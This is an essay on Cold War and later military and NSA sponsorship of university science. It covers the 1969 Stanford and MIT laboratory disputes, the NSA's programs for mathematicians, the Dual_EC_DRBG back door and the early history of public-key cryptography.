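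Professors often didn't know why they had passed the second test. The Navy supported a superconducting accelerator at Stanford because it wanted the machine's very cold refrigerator, which could improve radar and electronic warfare systems on ships. The Army listed a study of disordered semiconductors as a contribution to night-vision equipment, and the professor in charge protested that there was no connection. The Army Research Office's chief scientist replied that basic research, "like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder". Both could have been sincere, because the professor was describing why he did the research and the Army was describing why it had picked his proposal over several others.

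### The protests of 1969

Universities began turning away from secret research before the largest protests. Carlson (1967), in *Scholars and Secrecy*, reported that more and more universities were refusing secret contracts. Harvard already had a ban, but Terman pointed out that its professors could still do classified work as consultants or through joint programs with MIT.

Stanford's dispute started in 1966, when the administration admitted that the electronics laboratories had been running a study for the CIA for eight years. Protesters then turned to SRI, which had contracts on chemical weapons and on counterinsurgency in Thailand. On April 9, 1969, students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days and used its printshop to publish their findings about the laboratory's contracts. The dean of engineering tried to prevent stricter rules by promising to end classified contracts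 in his school, but on April 24 the faculty senate adopted guidelines that effectively banned classified research from the campus. The ban affected about $2 million in contracts.

SRI was harder to deal with because of its size. Most members of a committee of faculty and students wanted Stanford to sell it, with a ban on research into chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other subjects they considered morally offensive. A radical minority wanted the university to take control of the institute and change what it did. The institute's staff opposed any restrictions. In May the trustees decided to let SRI go without restrictions, so the university gave up its power over the research that students had objected to most. SRI would pay Stanford 1 percent of its revenue each year for its independence, up to a total of $25 million. At its 1969 revenue of $58 million, reaching that total would have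 taken 43 years.

At MIT, graduate students in physics called for a one-day research strike on March 4, 1969, to protest the misuse of science. Most laboratories worked more or less as usual that day. But the protests continued, and in April MIT's administration appointed a panel under William Pounds, dean of the management school, to review the two laboratories. MIT temporarily banned classified research while the panel met.

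### The case for the laboratories

Roger Woodbury, the Instrumentation Laboratory's deputy director, defended the laboratory before the panel. He said that without it, industry might have needed another twenty years to make the same advances in inertial guidance. He described a prototype that was too big and impractical for any company to sell but proved that the principle worked. This is a plausible account of what a university laboratory can do that a company can't, though Woodbury was not a neutral judge. Under questioning, he conceded that the laboratory received no money for truly unrestricted research.

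Lincoln's staff said that their connection to MIT let them give the Pentagon honest advice. They had reviewed Sentinel, a planned defense against ballistic missiles, and their briefings convinced officials that it would not be effective. The linguist Noam Chomsky, a member of the panel and a prominent critic of the Vietnam War, did not doubt their integrity, but he thought that a laboratory with only military money and only security-cleared staff would represent a narrow range of opinion. The Sentinel review is good evidence that Lincoln could give its sponsor unwelcome technical advice, but weaker evidence of whether the staff would have questioned the sponsor's aims.

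Jobs were also at stake. A union representing 860 laboratory employees threatened to go to court if MIT cut back their research. Bridger counted 173 letters to the panel in support of the laboratories or the status quo and 25 against, though many of the supporters worked at the laboratories.

The laboratories had produced useful civilian technology and science. MIT's Whirlwind computer project led to collaborations with IBM, and Lincoln did radio astronomy and tests of relativity. Wiesner, by then MIT's provost, said the laboratories gave the university access to sophisticated equipment and ideas. Lowen concedes that Stanford's rise and its ties to high-tech industry proved Terman shrewd.

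Leslie is less impressed by the economic benefits. The companies that grew up around MIT's laboratories relied almost entirely on defense money, and he argues that they did nothing to reverse the decline of American industry. This claim would be easier to judge if MIT had also built a large laboratory for civilian problems. Louis Smullin, the head of its microwave tube laboratory, proposed pursuing civilian goals on Lincoln's model in the 1950s but got no support. The panel also heard from Paul Easton, a former Lincoln physicist, who said that his work on missile defense had been easy and that his colleagues spent hours playing the stock market. He was only one unhappy former employee, but if his group was typical, these laboratories were wasting some of their talent.

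### Why MIT gave up one laboratory and kept the other

The panel recommended that MIT keep both laboratories and move them toward civilian work. It wanted the Instrumentation Laboratory to stop working on Poseidon immediately, and it proposed a standing committee to advise on new contracts. Chomsky wanted tighter limits, including an end to counterinsurgency work and weapons development, but he also wanted MIT to keep the laboratories.

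MIT had already successfully converted one laboratory from defense to mostly civilian work. In 1966 its Fluid Mechanics Laboratory had $300,000 in research contracts, all from defense sponsors. By 1969 the total had doubled and only 35 percent was defense money, because the staff had applied the same physics to air pollution, desalination and medicine. But the Instrumentation Laboratory spent more than 170 times the value of those 1966 contracts, and nobody had found civilian sponsors on that scale. In March 1970 Ascher Shapiro, of the Fluid Mechanics Laboratory, told the faculty that converting the big laboratories would only increase competition for scarce civilian money, and he recommended separating them from MIT instead.

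By then MIT had replaced Draper as director, and he was telling reporters he had been fired. In May 1970 the university announced that it would separate from the laboratory. President Howard Johnson said MIT had no right to damage the laboratory with restrictions that neither it nor its sponsors would accept. The laboratory, which MIT had renamed after Draper, became an independent nonprofit company in 1973.

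MIT kept Lincoln, even though the laboratory got nearly all its money from the Pentagon and had designed a radar used in the Vietnam War. The radar could detect people moving through foliage, and the military had sent one to protect an American camp in Vietnam. Bridger thinks two things saved Lincoln. It had a reputation as a critic of missile defense, while the Instrumentation Laboratory was helping to build an unpopular weapon. It was also in the suburbs, so MIT could move its remaining classified projects there and calm the campus without losing the contracts. The second reason suggests that the settlement was partly about where secret research took place, not only about whether a university should do it.

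### The Mansfield Amendment

While universities were arguing about secret research, Congress restricted military funding for open research. Section 203 of the military authorization act for fiscal 1970, known as the Mansfield Amendment after Senator Mike Mansfield, barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The amendment did not address secrecy, but it threatened basic research with no obvious military use, the kind of work many critics of the laboratories thought universities should be doing.

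Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that the House had already voted to drop the original rule for the following year. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was applying it more strictly than the law required, by stopping some projects that used money from earlier years. Congress then replaced the rule with a looser one, which required only that the Secretary of Defense consider the research to have a "potential relationship" to a military function.

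The amendment's direct effect is uncertain, although historians and activists have often treated it as a turning point. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981), written by critics of military research, says it had an immediate impact and forced the Pentagon to do much more of its research in its own laboratories. At Stanford, however, it made little difference to the kind of work the Pentagon funded. Most of the contracts there predated the amendment and already met its test. Officials mainly had to write down a military purpose they had previously left unstated.

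The amendment also probably did not cause the whole decline in funding. By Science for the People's figures, the department's support for basic research peaked in 1965–66, several years before the amendment, and had fallen by nearly half in constant dollars by the mid-1970s. The Defense Science Board, a group of Pentagon advisers, later blamed the breach with universities mainly on academics' opposition to the Vietnam War, and said the amendment had made the breach worse. From about 1976 the Pentagon tried to repair the relationship. Over three years its spending on basic research rose by about 30 percent, and the part that went to universities rose by nearly 70 percent.

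### After the separations

Stanford's ban removed secret contracts from the campus, but much of the work continued elsewhere. One of the electronics laboratories closed, and 25 of its staff moved to SRI along with contracts worth $800,000 and another $300,000 in overhead. Six more started businesses. If the laboratory had been keeping these people from academic research, some of them might have returned to it when the laboratory closed. They mostly followed the contracts, which suggests that the laboratory had brought in additional researchers more than it had drawn them away from the academic departments.

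Unclassified military research continued at Stanford. In February 1971, nearly two years after the ban, its faculty held 111 defense contracts worth $14.1 million, compared with $16.4 million in military contracts in 1969. The drop is close to the $2 million in classified contracts that the ban affected, though the two totals may not count the same things. Stanford still depended on defense money in 1972, when its president, Richard Lyman, warned that barring military recruiters could cost it $16.4 million in defense and space contracts, according to a press release in the A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive*, a collection kept by former protesters.

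At MIT the separation changed even less. The Draper Laboratory stayed in its buildings beside the campus, and after some early cuts it prospered on work for the Trident and Minuteman missiles and the space shuttle. It still trained MIT students in the same subjects, with graduate students doing research there as Draper Fellows and undergraduates attending its seminars. MIT no longer controlled the laboratory's contracts or had to answer for them, so Leslie's conclusion that "in every way that mattered, nothing had changed except on paper" is a little too strong.

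Lincoln did not become the more civilian laboratory the panel had wanted. It took up some research on health and energy in the 1970s but then moved further toward military applications. By the 1980s, about a quarter of its budget came from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defense program. A second MIT panel found in 1986 that Lincoln had not met the 1969 goals. The provost, John Deutch, agreed that the attempt to broaden its work had failed and blamed the government's priorities, but MIT took no steps to give up the laboratory.

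The bans and separations changed who managed the laboratories and where secret work took place, but they left in place most of the open contracts, which had probably done more to influence which problems professors chose. These results therefore don't show that military sponsorship had little effect on the departments. The national cuts in defense funding are a better test of the money's effect. Gross and colleagues found that fewer new PhDs went to work in the defense industry after those cuts. A comparable change is much harder to find at MIT and Stanford, which removed laboratories but kept much of their military funding.

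## Mathematicians and the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) makes codes for the US government and breaks those of other countries. It has mainly needed mathematicians, whereas the military work at MIT and Stanford needed large laboratories. The NSA has hired some mathematicians for whole careers and brought in others for a summer or a year. Since 1987 it has also made open grants for university research, though the sums have been small compared with what the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission spent on physics. The agency keeps much of its relationship with mathematicians secret.

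### The advisers of 1951

The Armed Forces Security Agency, which became the NSA in 1952, set up a Special Cryptologic Advisory Group in 1951. Christensen, a mathematician at Northern Kentucky University, lists twelve members, including John von Neumann of the Institute for Advanced Study, Saunders Mac Lane of the University of Chicago, Hassler Whitney of Harvard, and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs, the founder of information theory. Six members worked for universities or the Institute, and the other six for companies such as IBM and National Cash Register.

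The group held five two-day meetings between June 1951 and March 1952. The agency's staff described the wartime attack on the German Enigma machine and their progress against a Soviet system they called ALBATROSS, and showed the members their computing machines. The group recommended a separate research organization within the agency, more high-speed computers, and more use of outside contractors for basic research. According to NSA records of its discussions, the group expected its members to help mainly as individuals. The meetings took ten days in total, and none of the six academics had to give up a university post.

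### Summers at UCLA

One of the advisers, Charles Tompkins of George Washington University, wanted a continuing research project. The agency agreed to try a summer symposium, which it named SCAMP, for Special Committee Advising on Mathematical Problems. It met in July and August 1952 at a National Bureau of Standards institute on the campus of the University of California at Los Angeles. Fourteen outside mathematicians took part, eight for the whole session. Twelve came from universities, including Yale, Princeton, Kentucky and North Texas State. The program cost $37,197, according to NSA's *SCAMP 1953* (1953), a memo to the agency's director.

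Stewart Cairns of the University of Illinois ran the symposium and had only about three months to prepare it, too little time for normal security clearances. According to his *Report on SCAMP* (1952), he therefore recruited mostly people who seemed likely to pass a background check and kept most of the work at "confidential", a low level of classification. He also chose the main topic, finite projective planes, partly because it was unclassified.

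A finite projective plane is a finite set of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. The smallest nontrivial plane has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. Its order is 2, one less than the number of points on a line. Mathematicians knew that no plane of order 6 existed, but they did not know whether there was one of order 10.

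The connection with codebreaking was permutations, which are rearrangements of a list. Many cipher machines of the time scrambled letters with wired wheels, and each wheel permuted the alphabet. A computer search for a projective plane also has to work through enormous numbers of permutations, so Cairns thought a good method for one problem might work for the other.

Because the planes were an open subject, other mathematicians in Los Angeles could attend the seminars, and the institute could distribute some of the papers. Truman Botts of the University of Virginia found a short new proof that there is no plane of order 6. Adrian Albert of Chicago planned to publish his results in a journal if he got approval. The papers from the closed meetings went only to the agency and the participants.

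In 1953 the NSA held a second session, at the higher "secret" level and at about twice the cost. One purpose was to create a pool of cleared mathematicians the agency might use later (Cairns, *Report on SCAMP 1953*, 1953). Cairns thought that to attract professors, the program had to pay about one-ninth of their academic salary for each month, plus something toward their summer rent. This roughly matched their academic-year pay, so it gave them little financial reason to leave their universities. One recruit had trouble with his clearance after the program had promised him a place. The program still paid him, but he worked on open problems in a different building.

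Cairns also thought the agency's staff needed the visitors. He borrowed a distinction between "monastic" and "secular" mathematics from a colleague at the Office of Naval Research. NSA mathematicians had to live a partly monastic life, he wrote, and without outside contacts they might miss relevant open research or lose the stimulation that good work requires.

Some of the agency's codebreakers disagreed. In *Comments on Dr. Cairns' Memo of 24 March 1953 to NSA SAB*, Sinkov (1953) forwarded a memo by Frank Raven, who called teaching outsiders the agency's techniques a security threat. Raven added that requiring clearances would exclude people such as Stanislaw Ulam, who were especially well suited to the research. He expected the program to produce something useful in ten or fifteen years, and would have preferred a fully cleared panel to work on current problems. Sinkov, the technical director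 of Raven's office, proposed two separate programs. Their objection was reasonable, because visitors could help directly only if they knew a lot about the agency's problems, and they would then take secrets back to their universities.

As far as the records show, the early sessions did not draw professors away from their universities permanently. Richard Leibler, one of the fourteen outsiders of 1952, was running the NSA's mathematical research division by the summer of 1953, but he had come from the Sandia Corporation, which worked on nuclear weapons, rather than from a university. SCAMP continued long after its trial summer. IDA, the nonprofit that runs research centers for the NSA, still describes it as an intensive summer program, though the letters now stand for Special Conference on Applied Mathematical Problems.

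### The Princeton center

The NSA also wanted mathematicians who would work on its problems all year. In 1959 it had the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) open a Communications Research Division in Princeton, near the university's mathematics department and the Institute for Advanced Study. By 1964, twelve universities oversaw IDA for the Defense Department, according to INFORMS's *Institute for Defense Analyses*.

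Princeton University built von Neumann Hall for the center. Many of the center's mathematicians were faculty members and scholars on contract, according to the Princeton Alumni Weekly (2013), so a professor could do secret work without leaving town or resigning. The center's effect on the university is therefore hard to judge from a faculty list.

The center became a target of protests against the Vietnam War. In 1968 the universities gave up their oversight of IDA, but the center stayed in von Neumann Hall. Protests grew again after the American invasion of Cambodia in 1970, and the university administration barely avoided a physical confrontation between students and police. IDA then used an option in its lease to stay another five years. In 1975 it moved the center two miles away, where it remains.

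As at MIT, the separation changed who was responsible for the work more than it changed the work itself. IDA became independent with no change in its mission. Princeton does not allow classified research on campus, but its professors may spend a day a week on outside activities, including classified consulting. The university asks how many days they spend and where, but not what they worked on, so even Princeton has only a partial record of how much its mathematicians do for the government.

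IDA renamed the center in 1989 and opened a second one in La Jolla, California. Together they employ more than 70 mathematicians and computer scientists with doctorates, according to IDA's *Wayne Raskind, Begins role as Director of CCR-P*. That is as many people as a large university department has. A third center, in Maryland, concentrates on computing.

### The largest employer of mathematicians

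Writers often describe the NSA as the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, or even the world. The NSA itself made the claim about the United States, without giving a number, on a recruiting-style page that was on its website by 2008. The agency keeps the number secret, and outsiders have no other way to count its mathematicians. Its total staff is in the tens of thousands, but that includes many linguists, engineers and administrators.

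Scientific American's *Mathematicians and Computer Scientists Shrug over the NSA Hacking* (2013) cites an estimate that the NSA hired 30 to 40 mathematicians a year. The estimate came from Samuel Rankin, who directed the Washington office of the American Mathematical Society (AMS). If those mathematicians stayed for 25 years on average, the agency would employ 750 to 1,000 of them. No university department comes close to that, so the claim that the NSA is the largest employer of mathematicians is plausible. But it also depends on whom the agency counts as a mathematician. Universities usually count only people with doctorates, while the NSA may include people with a bachelor's or master's degree.

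When Rankin made his estimate, American universities were awarding roughly 1,800 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics. His 30 to 40 hires would be about 2 percent of that total, even if all of them had just finished a doctorate. Roughly half of the new doctorates went to foreign citizens, who normally can't get a clearance, so the agency may have hired around 4 percent of those who were eligible. Both figures are far below the share in physics in 1953, when the Atomic Energy Commission hired three quarters of the new PhDs it had supported.

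We can't tell from these percentages whether the agency hired the most promising people, but it does try to. It runs a summer program for talented undergraduates and another for graduate students, and it sends recruiters to a few dozen universities each year. In 2002 its head of human resources told Congress that the agency had a better chance of hiring students if it contacted them early. If it hired several of the best young number theorists each year, the field would lose more than 2 percent of its future research. But the best students also have the best academic offers, and in November 2014 the agency's director complained at Stanford about how hard it was to recruit people.

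### A small grant program

The NSA's open grants are easier to study because the AMS helps administer them. *Breach of Trust* (Bohannon, 2015), an article in *Science*, reported that the agency would spend $4 million that year on its Mathematical Sciences Program. The money covered research grants, conferences, summer programs for undergraduates, and sabbaticals for professors who came to work at the agency. Other federal agencies were giving mathematicians more than $400 million a year, so the NSA program added at most about 1 percent.

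Bohannon also used an open-source program called scholar.py to search Google Scholar for papers that acknowledged NSA support. Most of the papers he found carried one of two grant codes. The number of papers grew through the Cold War and into the 1990s, dipped between 1999 and 2002, and then rose quickly, to over 500 in 2013.

This count probably overstates the importance of the mathematics grants. Dividing $4 million by 500 papers gives $8,000 a paper, which pays for very little research. Some of the papers probably had other sponsors, and some may have come from NSA contracts outside the program, since Bohannon searched for papers in any field that acknowledged NSA support. An acknowledgment also doesn't show that a paper depended on the grant.

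The money mattered more in a few areas. David Vogan of MIT, then the president of the AMS, told Bohannon that the amount was not trivial for number theory and probability. Egon Schulte of Northeastern University had a grant for research in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements. In 2014 the program received 304 research proposals and funded 45:

| Subject | Grants in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Number theory | 13 |
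| Algebra | 12 |
| Discrete mathematics, including combinatorics | 10 |
| Probability | 7 |
| Statistics | 3 |

These figures come from NSA's *Grants for Research in the Mathematical Sciences* (2014), which also explains how the agency chose proposals. An AMS-appointed panel ranked the proposals in each subject, and the agency used the rankings to decide which to fund. It tried to fund about the same proportion in each subject, so within the five subjects its funding mostly followed what mathematicians wanted to work on. The project titles are typical of pure mathematics, such as "Rational Points and Brauer Groups". But someone working on differential equations had to fit their proposal into one of the five subjects or look for funding elsewhere.

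The program did not accept proposals on cryptology, the science of making and breaking codes. The agency's stated reason is that a grant might look like an endorsement of a particular approach to cryptography. Because of this exclusion, the grants were unlikely to steer mathematicians directly toward secret work, but they may have helped with recruiting by making the agency familiar to mathematics departments.

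The NSA also would not give research grants to people whose research already had federal support for the same period. In 2014, sixteen researchers declined an award because the National Science Foundation or the Army was funding them. The rule was meant to spread scarce money among more people. It probably made the grants more useful than their size suggests, since most recipients had no other federal grant for their research.

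The program still exists in 2026 but no longer funds new research grants, which were its most important part. NSA's *Math Sciences Program*, the agency's notice to applicants, cites "continuing budgetary reasons" for ending both standard grants and those for young investigators. The notice still advertises sabbaticals and offers money for workshops, undergraduate research and conferences, with a maximum of $25,000 for a conference.

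The NSA has given universities much more money for computer security than for mathematics. It sponsored research groups within university departments, called "lablets", and by 2015 each had received between $2.5 million and $4.5 million, according to Bohannon. One lablet could therefore have received as much as the whole mathematics program spent in a year. If NSA money changed what universities study, it probably did so more in computer science than in mathematics.

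### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

Mathematicians paid little attention to these ties until 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of secret documents. The public argued mostly about the agency's collection of phone and email records, but many mathematicians were more interested in a standard for generating random numbers, because somebody appeared to have used good mathematics to sabotage it.

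Computers need unpredictable numbers to encrypt data such as bank transactions. These numbers usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a short secret number into a long sequence that looks random. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together by a geometric rule. Multiplying a point by a whole number, which means adding together that many copies of it, is easy, but if the curve is large enough, working backward from the result to the number is practically impossible.

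The standard specifies two points on the curve, P and Q. The generator starts with a secret number *s* and repeats these steps:

1. It multiplies P by *s* and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new secret, *t*.
2. It multiplies Q by *t*, drops 16 bits from the horizontal coordinate of that result, and releases the rest as random output.
3. It replaces *s* with *t* and starts again.

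This is secure only if nobody knows how P and Q are related. Suppose that whoever chose them knows a number *e* such that P = *e*Q. This person sees an output, tries the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and finds the point *t*Q. Multiplying it by *e* gives *te*Q, which equals *t*P. The horizontal coordinate of *t*P is the generator's next secret, so the person can predict everything it produces from then on. Anyone who doesn't know *e* would still have to do the impossible calculation.

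Two Microsoft researchers, Niels Ferguson and Dan Shumow, pointed out this possibility in 2007. They showed that a back door could exist, but not that anyone held its key. The evidence became much stronger when Snowden's documents revealed that the NSA was the sole author of the algorithm and had worked behind the scenes to get NIST to adopt it. In its 2013 budget request, the agency also sought money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". *New Evidence of NSA Weakening* (2014) recounts a Reuters report that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with the security company RSA, which became the most important distributor of the generator.

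NIST withdrew its support for the standard in April 2014. A review that July found that NIST had deferred to the NSA because the NSA knew much more about elliptic curves. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* reports that Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, concluded in comments for NIST that the standard "almost certainly" contained a back door for the NSA.

The NSA could have answered the charge by explaining how it chose P and Q. Woit (2015), in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, complained that the NSA refused to cooperate with NIST's investigation on this point. When people asked about the choice during the standard's development, the agency apparently told them they could not discuss it publicly. Without an explanation or the number *e*, outsiders can't prove the back door existed, but the circumstantial evidence is strong.

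### The argument over ties

In December 2013 the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* published a letter from Alexander Beilinson of the University of Chicago, who wanted the society to cut all ties with the NSA. Beilinson, who grew up in the Soviet Union, told Bohannon that the scale of the spying made the United States resemble a bloated version of that country. Two months later, *The NSA Back Door to NIST*, by Thomas Hales of the University of Pittsburgh, explained the mathematics of the suspected back door, a flaw Hales considered deliberate.

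In *Mathematicians Discuss the Snowden Revelations*, Harris (2014) and his co-editor Allyn Jackson admitted that the editors of the *Notices* had struggled to find people to defend the agency, and suggested that some of those who refused might have been under legal restrictions. The published debate was a poor guide to what mathematicians thought, because critics could write freely while the people who knew most about the agency's work often couldn't.

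From 2002 to 2006, Keith Devlin of Stanford worked on an unclassified government project for the intelligence agencies on finding useful intelligence in huge amounts of data. He could publish his results, but his sponsors asked him not to make public statements about the project. He complied until the disclosures, which left him feeling betrayed. He then wrote that the project had convinced him that mass surveillance was unlikely to stop terrorist attacks, and he urged other mathematicians to stop working with the agencies.

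Andrew Odlyzko of the University of Minnesota took a middle position. He called the deliberate weakening of security standards inexcusable and wanted more oversight of the NSA. But he thought the agency did important work and was not a rogue organization. He opposed cutting ties with it and did not discourage his students from applying for jobs there.

Richard George, an NSA mathematician for 41 years, was more willing to defend the agency's conduct. He wrote that his colleagues "would not dream of violating U.S. citizens' rights", and that he had heard only innuendo about weaknesses in algorithms linked to the agency. This was some evidence about the people he knew, but it did not answer the question about P and Q. Michael Wertheimer, who had recently retired from the NSA, defended it in a later issue. The cryptographers Matthew Green, Ethan Heilman and Bruce Schneier replied that his article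 was misleading and that he had never actually denied the back door (*More on the AMS and NSA*, 2015).

Vogan, the society's president, thought deliberately breaking encryption software would be like falsifying medical research for profit. He urged the AMS to rethink its relationship with the agency, but its other leaders had little interest in even making a public statement. He described one meeting on the subject as "terrible". By his account, most ordinary members weren't interested either. The society's council discussed prizes, dues and fellowships in January 2015, at the last meeting Vogan chaired as president. The contents of the AMS's *Council Minutes* (2015) list no item on the NSA.

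The society took no action and kept reviewing the agency's grants. Tom Leinster of the University of Edinburgh argued in *The AMS Must Justify Its Support of the NSA* (2015) that this was as political as ending the cooperation. He was right that the society's help gave the agency some respectability. But the AMS also had a practical reason to continue, because its panels gave mathematicians a say in who received the money. Cutting ties would have cost some of them their grants without doing much to restrain the NSA.

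Most mathematicians had no NSA grant to lose, because only about 1 percent of federal funding was at stake, so dependence on the agency's money is unlikely to be the main reason for the lack of action. Phillip Rogaway, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, did say of researchers in general that most had never met a funding source they didn't like. But jobs for their students and friendships with people at the agency may have mattered more to mathematicians. Many may also have thought, like Odlyzko, that an agency could do both necessary and inexcusable things.

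### The effect on mathematics

From the available numbers, the NSA does not appear to have drained university mathematics as a whole. Its yearly hires were a small share of new doctorates, and many of the academics who worked for it kept their university posts. The agency pays sabbatical visitors half their salary during the academic year and all of it in the summer, and they then return to their universities. The field loses each visitor's open research for a year or so. It may gain some new ideas in return, but Hales joked that colleagues who came back from the NSA seemed to have amnesia about their work there.

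The loss may be larger in particular subjects. The agency has special uses for number theory, algebra and combinatorics, so its recruits probably aren't spread evenly across mathematics. Thirty people a year would matter much more if most came from two or three of these specialties. Checking this would require knowing each recruit's subject, which the NSA doesn't publish.

The evidence that the NSA reshaped mathematics is weak too. The first SCAMP concentrated on finite projective planes because mathematicians were already interested in them and could discuss them openly. Sixty years later, the agency divided its grants according to the proposals it received. In both cases the agency supported existing research that it might find useful. Such support can still make a subject grow faster, and the end of the research grants offers a way to test this. If number theorists without other federal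 money published less or changed subjects after the grants stopped, that would suggest the NSA had been influencing the field.

Nobody outside the government can tell how much mathematics the NSA has discovered and kept secret. Cairns thought the agency's problems were so close to open research that its staff might well obtain results of interest to pure mathematicians. Some university mathematicians may therefore have spent years proving things the NSA already knew. Secrecy can also last long after the work has lost its military value. The NSA did not release Cairns's reports on the 1952 and 1953 SCAMP sessions until February 2014, during the argument over Dual_EC_DRBG.

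## Cryptography: an open university field beside a secret one

Cryptography, the science of codes, is one of the few subjects in which outsiders can measure how far ahead the secret researchers were. Government and company scientists had several major results two to sixteen years before anyone published them. In the rest of mathematics, the NSA mainly hired people and gave out a few grants, but in the late 1970s it tried to control what academic cryptographers could publish, and mostly failed.

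### Why universities had no cryptographers

In *Cryptology Goes Public*, Kahn (1979) recalls that for a long time the only American cryptologists outside the NSA were a few hundred hobbyists who solved puzzles on paper. Governments kept the subject secret because a country that suspects others of reading its messages may change its codes. Britain and the United States hid their wartime success against German ciphers for nearly thirty years, and American laws of 1933 and 1950 made it a crime to reveal official codebreaking secrets. A professor interested in codes could therefore find little to read and would have had trouble learning whether his results were new.

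He would also have had few customers. Swiss and other European firms sold cipher machines, but after the war many governments designed their own. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of secret lectures for new NSA employees, says the agency had a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States from the early 1950s until about 1970.

Computers ended this situation. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that a thief could otherwise tap the wire, record the message that told a machine to pay out, and replay it until the machine was empty. Coppersmith helped design IBM's cipher, which the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES gave university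 researchers a serious cipher and a practical reason to study it.

### How public-key encryption works

DES, like earlier ciphers, uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message. The sender and receiver must therefore share a secret key before they can communicate, and somebody has to deliver it safely. Couriers can do this for an army, but not for a company that wants to deal with thousands of strangers.

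Public-key encryption gives each user two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the person who holds the matching private key can decrypt it. Here is how the best-known method, RSA, works with numbers that are far too small to be safe:

1. Alice picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and keeps them secret. She multiplies them to get 33.
2. She uses the primes to find a matching pair of exponents, 3 and 7. She publishes 33 and the exponent 3, and keeps 7 to herself.
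3. Bob wants to send her the number 4. He raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, and divides by 33. He sends her the remainder, 31.
4. Alice raises 31 to the power of 7 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which is Bob's message.

The exponents 3 and 7 match because their product, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, which is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can do the same calculation and find Alice's private exponent. But if her primes are a hundred digits long, multiplying them is still easy, and nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to split the product.

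A related method, key exchange, lets two people create a shared secret over an open line. Each raises an agreed number to a secret power, divides by an agreed prime and sends the other the remainder. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, divides by the same prime and keeps the remainder, which is the same for both. An eavesdropper would have to work backward from a remainder to a secret power, which is also very hard for large numbers.

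### The two discoveries

James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was the first to have the idea of public-key encryption. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reports that he was inspired by an unknown Bell Labs researcher in the Second World War, who had suggested that the receiver of a phone call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver could subtract it, and the sender would not need to know any secret. In 1970 Ellis showed that written messages could in principle work the same way, but he had no practical method.

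His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, and it was essentially RSA. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, described key exchange. GCHQ told the NSA about this work, which it called "non-secret encryption", but otherwise kept it secret.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford knew nothing about this work. In June 1976 they presented the idea of public keys at a computer conference, but they had no way to make it work. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an NSA history by Bomgardner, recounts a classified paper from that July in which Ellis said they had little idea how to do so. About a month later Diffie and Hellman had worked out key exchange, and they published it in November in "New Directions in Cryptography". Andrew Arenth of the NSA had already concluded in an October damage assessment that non-secret encryption was "a 'SECRET' no longer".

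Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle worked on another public-key system, which researchers had publicly broken by 1982. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA in 1977. *Scientific American* described it that August, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

Diffie tracked Ellis down in 1982 and took him to a pub in Cheltenham. When Diffie asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, Ellis replied, "that is what you did." GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997, shortly after Ellis died.

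The agencies had the idea of public-key cryptography for years but made little use of it. In 1981 Boak gave several reasons for the NSA's caution. Mathematicians had not found a fast way to factor large numbers, but few had tried hard, because the problem had no commercial value. The keys would have to be long, and one garbled character would ruin a whole message. An impostor could send out his own public key under someone else's name.

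These were sensible worries, but publication helped with two of them. It gave mathematicians everywhere a reason to attack the factoring problem, so confidence in RSA could grow as they failed. The 1976 paper had also introduced digital signatures, in which a user applies the private key to a message and anyone can check the result with the public key. Signatures make impostors easier to catch, though people still need a trustworthy way to learn whose key is whose. Boak thought public keys might one day be useful for sending ordinary keys to small groups of users. Web browsers now use them in much the same way, but for billions of transactions.

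### Differential cryptanalysis

DES scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits, using a 56-bit key and sixteen rounds of the same procedure. Each round flips message bits wherever the corresponding key bit is 1, then feeds the resulting bits into eight lookup tables, each of which replaces six bits with four.

Differential cryptanalysis is a way to attack this kind of cipher. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way. Because the key flips the same bits in both, the difference between them as they enter a table doesn't depend on the key. Some input differences make particular output differences more likely. For one input difference to DES's first table, a single output difference turns up in 8 of the 32 possible pairs. If the attacker can link such likely differences through the whole cipher, and then sees the expected difference at the end,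 they can work out parts of the key.

Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (July 1990) described an attack that broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Sean Murphy also published the method that year, in an attack on a Japanese cipher. But the full DES held up surprisingly well. Biham and Shamir later estimated that to break it, an attacker would need the target's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choice.

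Coppersmith disclosed that his team at IBM had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. For example, the team did not allow any input difference to produce the same output difference in more than 8 of the 32 pairs. After discussions with the NSA, IBM decided not to publish its design rules, because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

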